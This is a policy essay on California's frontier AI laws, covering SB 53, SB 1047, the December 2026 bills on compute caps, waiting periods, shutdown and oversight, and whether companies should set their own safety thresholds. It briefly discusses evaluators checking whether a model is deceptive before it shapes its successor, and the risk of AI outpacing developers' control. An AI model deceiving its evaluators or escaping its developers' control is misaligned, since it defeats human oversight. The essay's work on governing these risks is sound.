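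Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes four main duties in the bill. Leading developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power went to safety work and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a company could devote to recursive self-improvement. The company would have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and could change them.

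A cap on the share of computing power a lab uses for self-improvement research does not by itself limit the amount of that research. If the cap is 20% and a lab's total computing power triples in a year, the lab can do three times as much self-improvement research at the end of the year as at the start and still comply. To hold the amount steady, the office would have to lower the cap by about 24% each quarter, from 20% to 15.2%, then 11.5%, 8.8% and 6.7%. A lab could also raise its allowance by buying more chips to serve customers, if the law counted those in the total. The bill therefore depends on the quarterly review, which the monthly reports would make possible.

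The waiting period slows the cycle more directly. A lab that trains a new generation of models every four months, each with help from the last, produces three a year. Adding a month's wait would reduce that to 2.4 and give evaluators time to find out whether a model is deceptive before it influences its successor.

Whether a lab complies could depend on the definition. The governor's summary describes an AI model designing its successor "without human input". If that phrase is read literally, a lab could avoid it by having one engineer approve each step. A wider definition would cover ordinary work at these companies, such as a programmer asking a model to fix a fault in training software. A lab might use 15% of its computing power for agents that run experiments by themselves and another 10% for AI assistants that engineers direct. Under a 20% cap, it would comply only if the narrow definition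 applied.

Accounts of the bill also differ on when the limits would apply. The first describes a cap that would apply from the start. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the office could intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then limit research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, require companies to spend a share of their computing power on reducing risk, or delay the internal use of new models. If a finding is required, a company can challenge it in court and carry on in the meantime, but an automatic cap would restrict the company while its challenge was pending.

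Becker said the bill would cover the five labs moving fastest, without naming them. That would spare small companies, but it is an odd way to decide whom a law covers. A lab cannot easily tell whether it is fifth or sixth, and it could leave the group because a competitor sped up, even if it had become no safer. The cost of the evaluators was still undecided.

The bill would give the Office of Emergency Services much more discretion than SB 53 does. In 2025 legislators would not even let the Attorney General change which developers SB 53 covered, but under this bill the office could change developers' obligations four times a year. The technology may well require such frequent changes. The office would still need staff who understand how frontier labs work, and legislators would have to say which risks justify a tighter cap. Otherwise, unelected officials would make the most important choices.

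McNerney introduced two further bills. One would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. Because this amounts to a cap of zero, officials would not need the calculations that the Becker bill requires, but the definition of recursive self-improvement would matter even more. The other bill would require continuous human oversight of AI development by the outside evaluators that an earlier law, presumably SB 813, established, making a voluntary scheme compulsory. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also mentions safety standards and emergency shutdown plans among the aims of the day's legislation.

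### The measures compared with SB 1047

| Measure | What it adds | Closest part of SB 1047 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Verification, apparently voluntary | Yearly audit, without the duty to have one | Signed 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Verification: rules for auditors | State rules for audits | Signed 9 September; registry due by January 2029 |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | No duty on developers | None | Report published 18 November |
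| November recommendations | Disclosure, verification and substantive duties | Reasonable care, audits, incident reports and shutdown | Advice to the legislature |
| ASSURE Act | Verification, and a state power to halt training | Yearly audit and full shutdown | Introduced 7 December |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Disclosure, verification and a substantive limit | Duties before internal use; nothing like the cap | Introduced 7 December |
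| McNerney's pause | Substantive duty | The duty not to train a risky model, which legislators removed in June 2024 | Introduced 7 December |
| McNerney's oversight bill | Verification | Yearly audit | Introduced 7 December |

None of the descriptions of the December bills mentions a general duty of reasonable care, which was central to SB 1047. Legislators seem to prefer specific duties that an official can check, such as a share of computing power or an auditor's presence. Specific duties are easier to enforce than a broad standard, but they don't cover dangers that nobody thought to list.

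### When new duties could begin

California's constitution bars committees from hearing a bill in a regular session until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of the house votes to waive the rule. For the bills introduced on 7 December, that day is 7 January, three days after Becerra becomes governor. A law he signs in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, but legislators can make it effective immediately by a two-thirds vote.

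A special session avoids the 31-day wait, and its laws take effect on the 91st day after it ends. That is why AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call one or use his existing powers. The case for acting quickly is stronger for incident reporting and shutdown plans, which companies could prepare in weeks, than for embedded auditors, who need standards and staff that the state has only begun to organise.

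### New York and Illinois

While California debated stronger duties, the SB 53 model spread to other states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended version drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million. It remains stricter than SB 53 in requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in 2026.

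A company can comply with similar laws more cheaply than with different ones, and when three large states have similar laws, a fourth is more likely to copy them. But states that copy a law also copy its gaps, and each legislature will have to separately correct the shared definition of a critical safety incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), co-written by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Working Group, argued that California's choices in implementing SB 53 would have consequences throughout the United States and abroad. If the December bills pass, states that copied California's law will have to choose whether to keep that version or adopt its replacement.

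### Federal pressure on state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Governor of California's statement *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) objected that the order threatened laws protecting the public, including California's rules on frontier models. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute; only Congress can, or a court that finds a conflict with federal law or the Constitution. A year later SB 53 was still in force, and Attorney General Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance with it.

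A challenger could argue that a state law unduly burdens commerce between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that argument against California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. SB 53 looks fairly safe from such a challenge because publishing a document in California puts little burden on business in Texas. A cap on computing power would be harder to defend if the computers were in Texas. The pork law regulated sales in California, so Becker's bill would be easier to defend if it made the cap a condition of doing business in the state.

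Congress could settle the matter by passing its own law. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This requirement is close to SB 1047's shutdown duty. By early December Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and Bonta said he was "not holding [his] breath".

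CSIS had suggested that Congress build a federal law on the common ground between the states. Such a law's effect on California would depend on whether it set a floor, which states could exceed, or a ceiling, which they could not. If the law copied SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline, California could still require reports within 72 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. The same distinction would determine whether California could require embedded auditors or cap computing power.

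In November, Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor. Companies that want one set of rules have good reason to prefer a ceiling, especially as California's law diverges from New York's and Illinois's. Newsom had offered to align the state with federal standards if they were protective enough, and in 2025 a federal copy of SB 53 would have met that condition. It would no longer do so if the December bills become law, but a ceiling set by Congress would override those bills without California's consent.

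## Whether the state may leave safety standards to the companies it regulates

SB 53 defines how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, but it sets no limit on how likely a developer may let one become. Two companies could both comply even if one accepted a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year and the other accepted a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

Part of this choice is technical. Biologists can estimate how much a model helps an amateur, and security engineers can estimate how hard its weights are to steal. But suppose the experts agreed that releasing a certain model without filters would create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that killed 5,000 people, and would speed up medical research enough to save two lives a year. On average, the release would cause half a death a year and prevent two.

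Some people would accept that trade, while others would refuse it because the people who might die never agreed to it, because they think a single disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or because much of the gain goes to shareholders. More biological evidence would not settle the disagreement. The developer also stands to earn revenue from the release, an interest that most of the people at risk do not share.

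Californians seem to differ at this basic level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 residents, in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The survey measured feelings, so nobody can derive a threshold from it, but the split makes it hard for any company to claim that its own threshold is what the public wants.

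The standards that SB 53 lets developers set for themselves cover only catastrophic risk. The law does not prescribe what values a model should express, such as how it should answer a question about abortion or whether it should flatter its users. Developers must publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, so a school can find out whether a developer meant a model for office work. Signatories to Europe's code of practice commit to somewhat more, since they agree to describe how they intend a model to behave, according to a brief by Alan Chan (2026) of the research organisation GovAI.

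### The case for the arrangement

Developers write their own frameworks because an elected legislature chose to let them and an elected governor agreed. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November 2026 by Ziosi and colleagues, gives the fullest defence of this choice.

Legislators face what some call an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while late rules may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims so that legislators can write better rules.

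The worry about early rules is serious. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on using race as a variable in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban may stop developers from using data on race to find and correct this. A legislature that had written a specific biology test into law in 2024 could have made a similar mistake, since Anthropic's quick biology tests had lost most of their value by early 2026.

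Expertise is a good reason to let developers design tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable, because knowing how a model works gives nobody special authority over other people's lives. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have it. Defenders can answer that designing tests and deciding how much danger is acceptable are hard to separate in practice. A legislature cannot set a limit of "no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance" if nobody can measure the chance, and a threshold such as "twice as well as with a search engine" is both a technical and a moral choice. This difficulty is the best reason for letting companies choose first, and it is also a reason for somebody else to review their choices.

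Waiting has its own drawback, which the evidence dilemma only partly captures. Ziosi and colleagues write that California's early decisions, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape how the state manages risk for years. If so, leaving those decisions to companies could also entrench mistakes, and those mistakes would favour the companies.

The weakest part of Ziosi and colleagues' defence is the claim that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". Under SB 53 the state receives incident reports and confidential summaries, but it gets no right to test a model or enter a laboratory. Ziosi and colleagues implicitly concede this when they recommend that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. They also write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter",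 so their defence depends on a further stage of regulation.

### Where the report's contributors went

The report discloses that several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the Working Group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of the writers, is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53.

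These moves do not show that anyone shaped the argument to please a future employer. The contributors did the work before they moved, and the report recommends more outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would cost AI companies money. The notes give no dates for when anyone began discussing a new job, so they do not rule out some influence. But the strength of an argument about evidence and early rules depends on its reasoning, regardless of who employs the person who made it.

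The moves show how small the pool of specialists is. Some of the same people advise the state on AI, work in its agencies and join the companies. Four contributors to the Carnegie report, including Cuéllar and its lead writer, Scott Singer, had also worked on the Working Group's report, so the fullest defence of "trust but verify" comes partly from the people who designed it. A state that relies on experts to check companies would need rules to manage this overlap, such as a waiting period before officials join a company they have overseen. SB 1047 had a conflict-of-interest rule for its own board.

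### What theories of delegated rule-making require

Governments have let firms write safety rules for decades, and scholars have worked out when this is defensible. Coglianese and Lazer's theory of management-based regulation offers less support for SB 53 than an early version of their paper suggests. In that version, they wrote that such regulation moves "policy discretion" from the regulator to the regulated firm, but in the published version they treat the purpose of a regulation as given. They ask how a state can best reach a goal it has already chosen, and leave aside whether the goal is worth its cost. Their reasons for trusting a firm to find the cheapest way of keeping bacteria out of chicken therefore do not justify letting it decide how many people may fall ill.

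In this theory, which Coglianese and Nash describe in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, the government directs firms to regulate themselves while also "reserving governmental power to oversee the adequacy" of what they do. SB 53 omits that power. Even with it, such strategies are unlikely to work well or reliably enough to be society's main approach in environmental policy, according to Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

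Coglianese and Crum apply the theory to AI by comparing regulation to a dog leash. They argue that a guardrail works only on a known road, and AI has no known road, so regulators should require a flexible leash instead. The leash protects others only if a human keeps "a firm grip on the handle". They describe a self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while its assigned human supervisor was allegedly watching television on a phone.

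In their account, the firm's own managers and engineers control the AI system day to day. That is sensible, but the state could still set the safety standard and fine a firm whose system harms someone. If each firm set its own standard and the state could only check that the firm followed it, the public might reasonably object.

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that each company write its own rules and that the state enforce them. This theory comes closest to SB 53 and shows most clearly what the law lacks. Braithwaite had interviewed more than 200 executives and thought a company's own inspectors were often better than the government's. At one Australian drug plant, three company inspectors arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year, with notice.

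Braithwaite did not think companies could be left alone, because a company that is more able to regulate itself is not necessarily more willing to. His model therefore combines the company's rules with decisions made by public authorities. The table compares the model's steps with SB 1047 and SB 53.

| Step in Braithwaite's model | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature sets minimum standards | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | Topics to cover, with no limit on risk |
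| The company writes its own rules | Yes | Yes |
| Citizens' groups comment on the draft | No | No |
| An agency approves the rules or sends them back | No, though a court could later find them inadequate | No |
| The company's inspectors must tell the agency if managers overrule them | No, but an outside auditor reports yearly | No |
| The state can punish a breach of the company's rules | Court orders, and fines after harm or at imminent risk | Fines of up to $1 million |

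SB 53 includes the second and last steps but almost nothing between them. SB 1047 did set a minimum standard, but neither bill required advance approval, so neither was enforced self-regulation in the full sense.

Approving AI developers' safety frameworks need not overwhelm a state agency with paperwork, because there are few developers. By comparison, the federal rule on chemical accidents that Coglianese and Lazer studied covers more than 25,000 facilities. Braithwaite studied American coal mines, where companies wrote plans for roof supports and dust, and officials approved them. Most approvals took one person a couple of days, and an unusual plan took up to thirty. If five AI developers each submitted four new or revised frameworks a year, and each framework took ten times as long as the hardest mine plan, approvals would take 6,000 working days a year, or about 27 full-time staff. Finding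 27 people with the right skills would be difficult.

Coglianese and Lazer also list conditions that favour reviewing a plan before it takes effect, including that nobody can say clearly in advance what makes a plan acceptable and that firms have reason to hide what they find. Both conditions fit frontier AI well. The condition that counts against review is a shortage of government resources, which explains why Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance and the United States did not. California faces the same kind of shortage, which more funding could reduce.

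Some safety standards should not be negotiated between a company and an agency. Braithwaite thought every mine in the country should have to meet the same limit on coal dust, set after a debate that included miners, insurers and epidemiologists, and that a mine unable to meet it should close. For AI, the equivalent would be a public limit on risk, with each company free to choose how to stay below it.

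Since nobody can yet state that limit precisely, a default may work better. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1992) suggests that an agency set a standard rule that applies unless a firm persuades it to accept a different one. The book recommends defaults that favor groups with little power, so that the powerful party has to justify any change. California could set "twice as well as with a search engine" as the default biology threshold. The imaginary developer A could still propose "three times", but that higher threshold would apply only after its evidence had convinced officials. This would keep most of the flexibility that defenders of SB 53 value and fit the book's general view that delegation should be "neither wholesale nor unconditional".

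### When the law adopts the companies' idea of compliance

Another danger is that regulated organisations may, over time, in effect decide what the law means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this "legal endogeneity". She studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. Employers created anti-discrimination offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman argued in *Working Law* (2016) that judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination.

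SB 53 speeds up the first part of this process by requiring every large developer to produce the document. The second part could happen through the courts. In a negligence case after an accident, a judge may look to the industry's published frameworks to see what a careful developer does. If every framework sets the threshold at "three times", that could become the standard of care. SB 813, one of the audit laws signed in September 2026, could have a similar effect. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. A developer could therefore show a jury a favourable audit even if the audit had tested little.

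But law often borrows good practice from the people it governs, and sometimes it should. Ayres and Braithwaite mention the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for American sales law, whose drafters deliberately drew on the best habits of merchants. That borrowing was fairly safe because merchants both buy and sell, so a custom that cheated buyers would also hurt merchants when they bought. The people whom an AI disaster would kill have no comparable part in forming the AI industry's customs. The words "not conclusive" leave courts free to guard against this problem by asking whether a safeguard worked, but Edelman's findings suggest that busy judges may not ask.

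### Democratic authority over AI companies

OpenAI has said that companies should not make these decisions alone. In its blueprint for federal law, published on 2 June 2026, it wrote that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms". Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and replied that a government which merely ratifies companies' proposals would not meet the spirit of a democratic process. To make its own choices, the government would need the capacity to develop policy itself.

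The blueprint supports this concern. OpenAI proposed a mandatory government evaluation before each release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. An outside auditor would test whether a company had followed its own framework. Khan points out that the company would still write the framework and the report and decide what to redact. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed giving the government authority to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as in aviation.

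Some critics think companies should have no part in writing the rules. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, preferred that current companies "define reasonable boundaries". In response, Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* warned against letting companies become "pseudo-governments". Braithwaite had considered a similar objection in 1982, that enforced self-regulation would encourage "industrial absolutism", Justice Louis Brandeis's phrase for corporations with the power of governments and none of the checks. Braithwaite replied that companies already make and enforce rules for their staff, and that enforced self-regulation would let a democratic government veto those rules.

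That reply works for Braithwaite's model but not for SB 53, which gives the state no veto over a company's rules. A defender of SB 53 can only make the weaker claim that a company has less absolute power if it must publish its rules and obey them. That claim is true, since before 2026 a developer could abandon its safety policy at any time without giving California a reason.

### Authorisation and public reasons

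These arguments suggest five tests for a rule that a company writes for itself. People have better reason to accept such a rule if someone with public authority approved the arrangement, they can learn the reasons for the rule, the people at risk had a say, someone independent checks the results, and the public can change the rule when it fails. No law passes all five tests perfectly, and a law can be worth having even if it fails several.

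SB 53 was well authorised, since large majorities in both houses passed it and the governor signed it. SB 1047 also won majorities in both houses, but the governor lawfully vetoed it, so it never had any authority. The bill's supporters cannot treat the legislature's vote as the public's true decision and the veto as an interruption of it.

Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have had legislators set the standard themselves, in general terms, and left courts to apply it. The term "unreasonable risk" may only pass the moral question from engineers to judges, but judges hear both sides, give reasons that a higher court can review, and do not profit from the sale of a model.

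SB 53's record on giving the public reasons is mixed. The legislature published findings, and two committee analyses set out arguments for and against the bill. But the explanation for the September 2025 cuts was thin, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the new text. Newsom's signing message promised Californians greater confidence. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that he said on another occasion that the bill "does a little, not enough". The second statement gives the public a better idea of what the bill does.

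Another gap in the law is that a developer must publish a justification for changing its framework but not for the framework it starts with. Developer A can set its threshold at "three times" in its first framework and never explain why three is safe enough, while developer C must give a reason for moving from two to three. OpenAI's federal blueprint goes further, since it would have companies explain why the risks that remain after safeguards are "appropriately managed". Adding that requirement to SB 53 would burden companies very little.

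SB 1047 would also have required companies to publish a safety protocol, and a company sued over a weak one would have had to defend its threshold in open court. Most protocols would never have reached a court, so the public would rarely have seen companies' reasons for their thresholds.

### A say for the people at risk

Neither bill gave the public a formal part in setting thresholds. Under SB 53, people can read a developer's framework and report incidents to the state, but they have no right to comment on a framework before it takes effect. They can also write to the developer, which does not have to reply.

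SB 53 reserves seats for ordinary interests only in the 14-member group it sets up to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The committee's analysis lists three members from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists, so the legislature knew how to include such people. SB 1047's proposed nine-member board would have had the more important job of approving thresholds and audit rules, but the bill reserved most of its seats for technical specialists. The public could still have objected to the rules the board approved, because California regulations normally go through a period of public comment.

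Most people do not understand biology tests, as companies can object, but they can understand a plainly worded question, such as whether a one in a thousand chance of an outbreak is worth faster medical research. Local knowledge can also improve a technical decision. Federal officials told Braithwaite that they had reversed their approval of mine roof plans because of protests by the miners who had to work under those roofs.

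Delay is a stronger objection. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission took six months on average to approve a nuclear plant's construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party did. Frontier developers release several models in that time. The state could avoid most of the delay by inviting comments on the framework for 30 days once a year, instead of on each release.

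Ayres and Braithwaite would give citizens' groups a permanent role in regulation, which they call tripartism. An agency and a company that deal with each other for years learn to cooperate, which is useful, but the agency may also adopt the company's point of view. A third party with access to the same discussions can object when that happens. The groups that would volunteer in California are not representative of the public, and several of them co-sponsored SB 53. An agency would have to choose among them, and those it rejected would complain. Even so, a union or a hospital association knows things about disasters that a developer's lawyers do not.

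A pathogen can spread beyond California to people who cannot vote there, such as those in Texas or India. This weakens any state's claim to speak for everyone at risk, but it does not strengthen the companies' claim, because those people cannot vote on company decisions either.

### Independent checking

SB 53 is weakest on verification. The state can punish a company for breaking a promise, but as ARI noted, it has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders may struggle to verify a company's report and suggests that outside evaluators could help. LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a developer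 must keep.

The ban on misleading statements, the protection for some whistleblowers and the Attorney General's powers under other laws have had some effect, since California sued OpenAI without needing an incident report. But they mostly apply after something has gone wrong or somebody has spoken up. SB 1047's yearly audit would have covered reasonable care, but the developer would have hired the auditor, so the bill would have only partly passed this test.

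### The power to revise

Under SB 53, developers can change their own safety rules much faster than the state can change the law. A developer can rewrite its framework at any time and has 30 days to publish the change. The state can tighten developers' duties only by passing a new law, because SB 53 gives no agency that power. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the final bill also dropped the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers.

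SB 1047 would have narrowed this difference through yearly state guidance and an adjustable computing threshold, and courts could have expected more care as the industry learned more. But developers would not have known exactly what a court would expect of them the following year.

An agency that can revise rules quickly is also easier to influence. Khan warns that a body that updates its own standards is always open to pressure from the most technically capable party involved, so binding rules should go through public notice and comment. This concern supports letting officials revise standards through that procedure, but it does not justify a law that lets the most technically capable party revise them itself.

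### Whether approving the procedure approves the thresholds

Suppose a legislator voted for SB 53 and then read the threshold of "three times" in developer A's framework. Did the legislator approve that threshold by voting for the bill?

In one sense, the legislature authorised the safety standards each developer chose, because it agreed to let developers choose them. People often authorise results they cannot foresee, as when they accept the winner of a fair election. Legislators who voted for SB 53 in 2025 could also find out roughly what a framework would contain, because a dozen companies had already published safety policies.

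In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let coal producers set prices, wages and working hours for their industry. Courts later accepted a system in which securities dealers regulated one another, because a public agency had the final word. Braithwaite, who discusses both, cites the view that judges mainly disliked letting companies regulate their competitors. Under SB 53 each company sets rules only for itself, so a similar challenge would probably fail. But the risk a company accepts falls on other people, whose position is closer to that of the coal producers' rivals than to the company's.

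In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), California's Supreme Court considered a proposed law in the city of Alhambra that would have tied firefighters' pay to what firefighters earned in Los Angeles. Opponents said this handed the city's decision to outsiders. The court disagreed because the proposal itself settled the basic policy, equal pay, and Los Angeles had reason to keep wages reasonable, since it had to pay them. SB 53, by contrast, doesn't settle the basic policy of how much risk is acceptable, and a developer saves money by setting a lax threshold. A court might well find that SB 53 delegates no lawmaking power at all, so the comparison is of little use in judging whether the law is valid. But it helps explain why the companies' choices don't feel like the public's.

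Silence could count as approval if someone had the power to object. If an agency could send back developer A's framework and chose not to, Californians could hold the agency responsible for the "three times" threshold and ask the governor to replace its director. SB 53 gives no one that power. The legislature can always pass another law, but if it doesn't, that may mean it approves of the threshold, is busy or has never read the framework. The better view is that SB 53 gives developers a legal right to set the threshold for the time being, without making their choice a public decision.

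### Trust that the public can withdraw

The case for leaving safety standards to companies depends heavily on the arrangement being temporary. The best argument for SB 53 is that the state did not know enough in 2025 to set standards, and that trusting companies would help it learn. Such trust is legitimate in the way a probationary licence is. A learner driver may use the road because an examiner will test him later and can refuse him a full licence. If no test were scheduled and the examiner could not refuse the licence, other drivers would have little reason to accept the arrangement.

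As of the end of 2026, revision is a real possibility in California. The state's November report proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and legislators have introduced bills on both. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called these proposals sweeping. A defender of SB 53 can fairly say the second stage has begun, little more than a year after the first.

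Legislators were supposed to learn from what companies disclosed under the law. But much of the pressure for change came from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which state officials say the law did not require the company to report, and from an investigation that OpenAI could have refused. Legislators should be able to get such evidence without relying on outsiders to notice an accident.

Congress could still prevent California from revising its approach by overriding state laws. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress adopt the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then bar the states from regulating the same risks. Khan fears a period in which the state laws are gone and the federal system does not yet work. According to Hashim and colleagues, an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead set a minimum that states could exceed, which would leave California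 free to revise its approach.

The state may also have too little time to revise the law. Hashim and colleagues report that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027. These forecasts may well be wrong. But a California law passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, so if the forecasts are right, a revision passed that year would take effect after the decisions it was meant to govern.

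Legislators could let developers choose their own thresholds for two years, after which a default standard set by the state would apply unless the legislature voted to renew the arrangement. Companies would then have to persuade legislators that their frameworks had worked, whereas today critics have to assemble a majority to change anything. A bad default standard could do harm if officials had not kept it up to date and the legislature was deadlocked. That risk is smaller if a developer can ask the agency for a different threshold and show its evidence, as Ayres and Braithwaite suggested.
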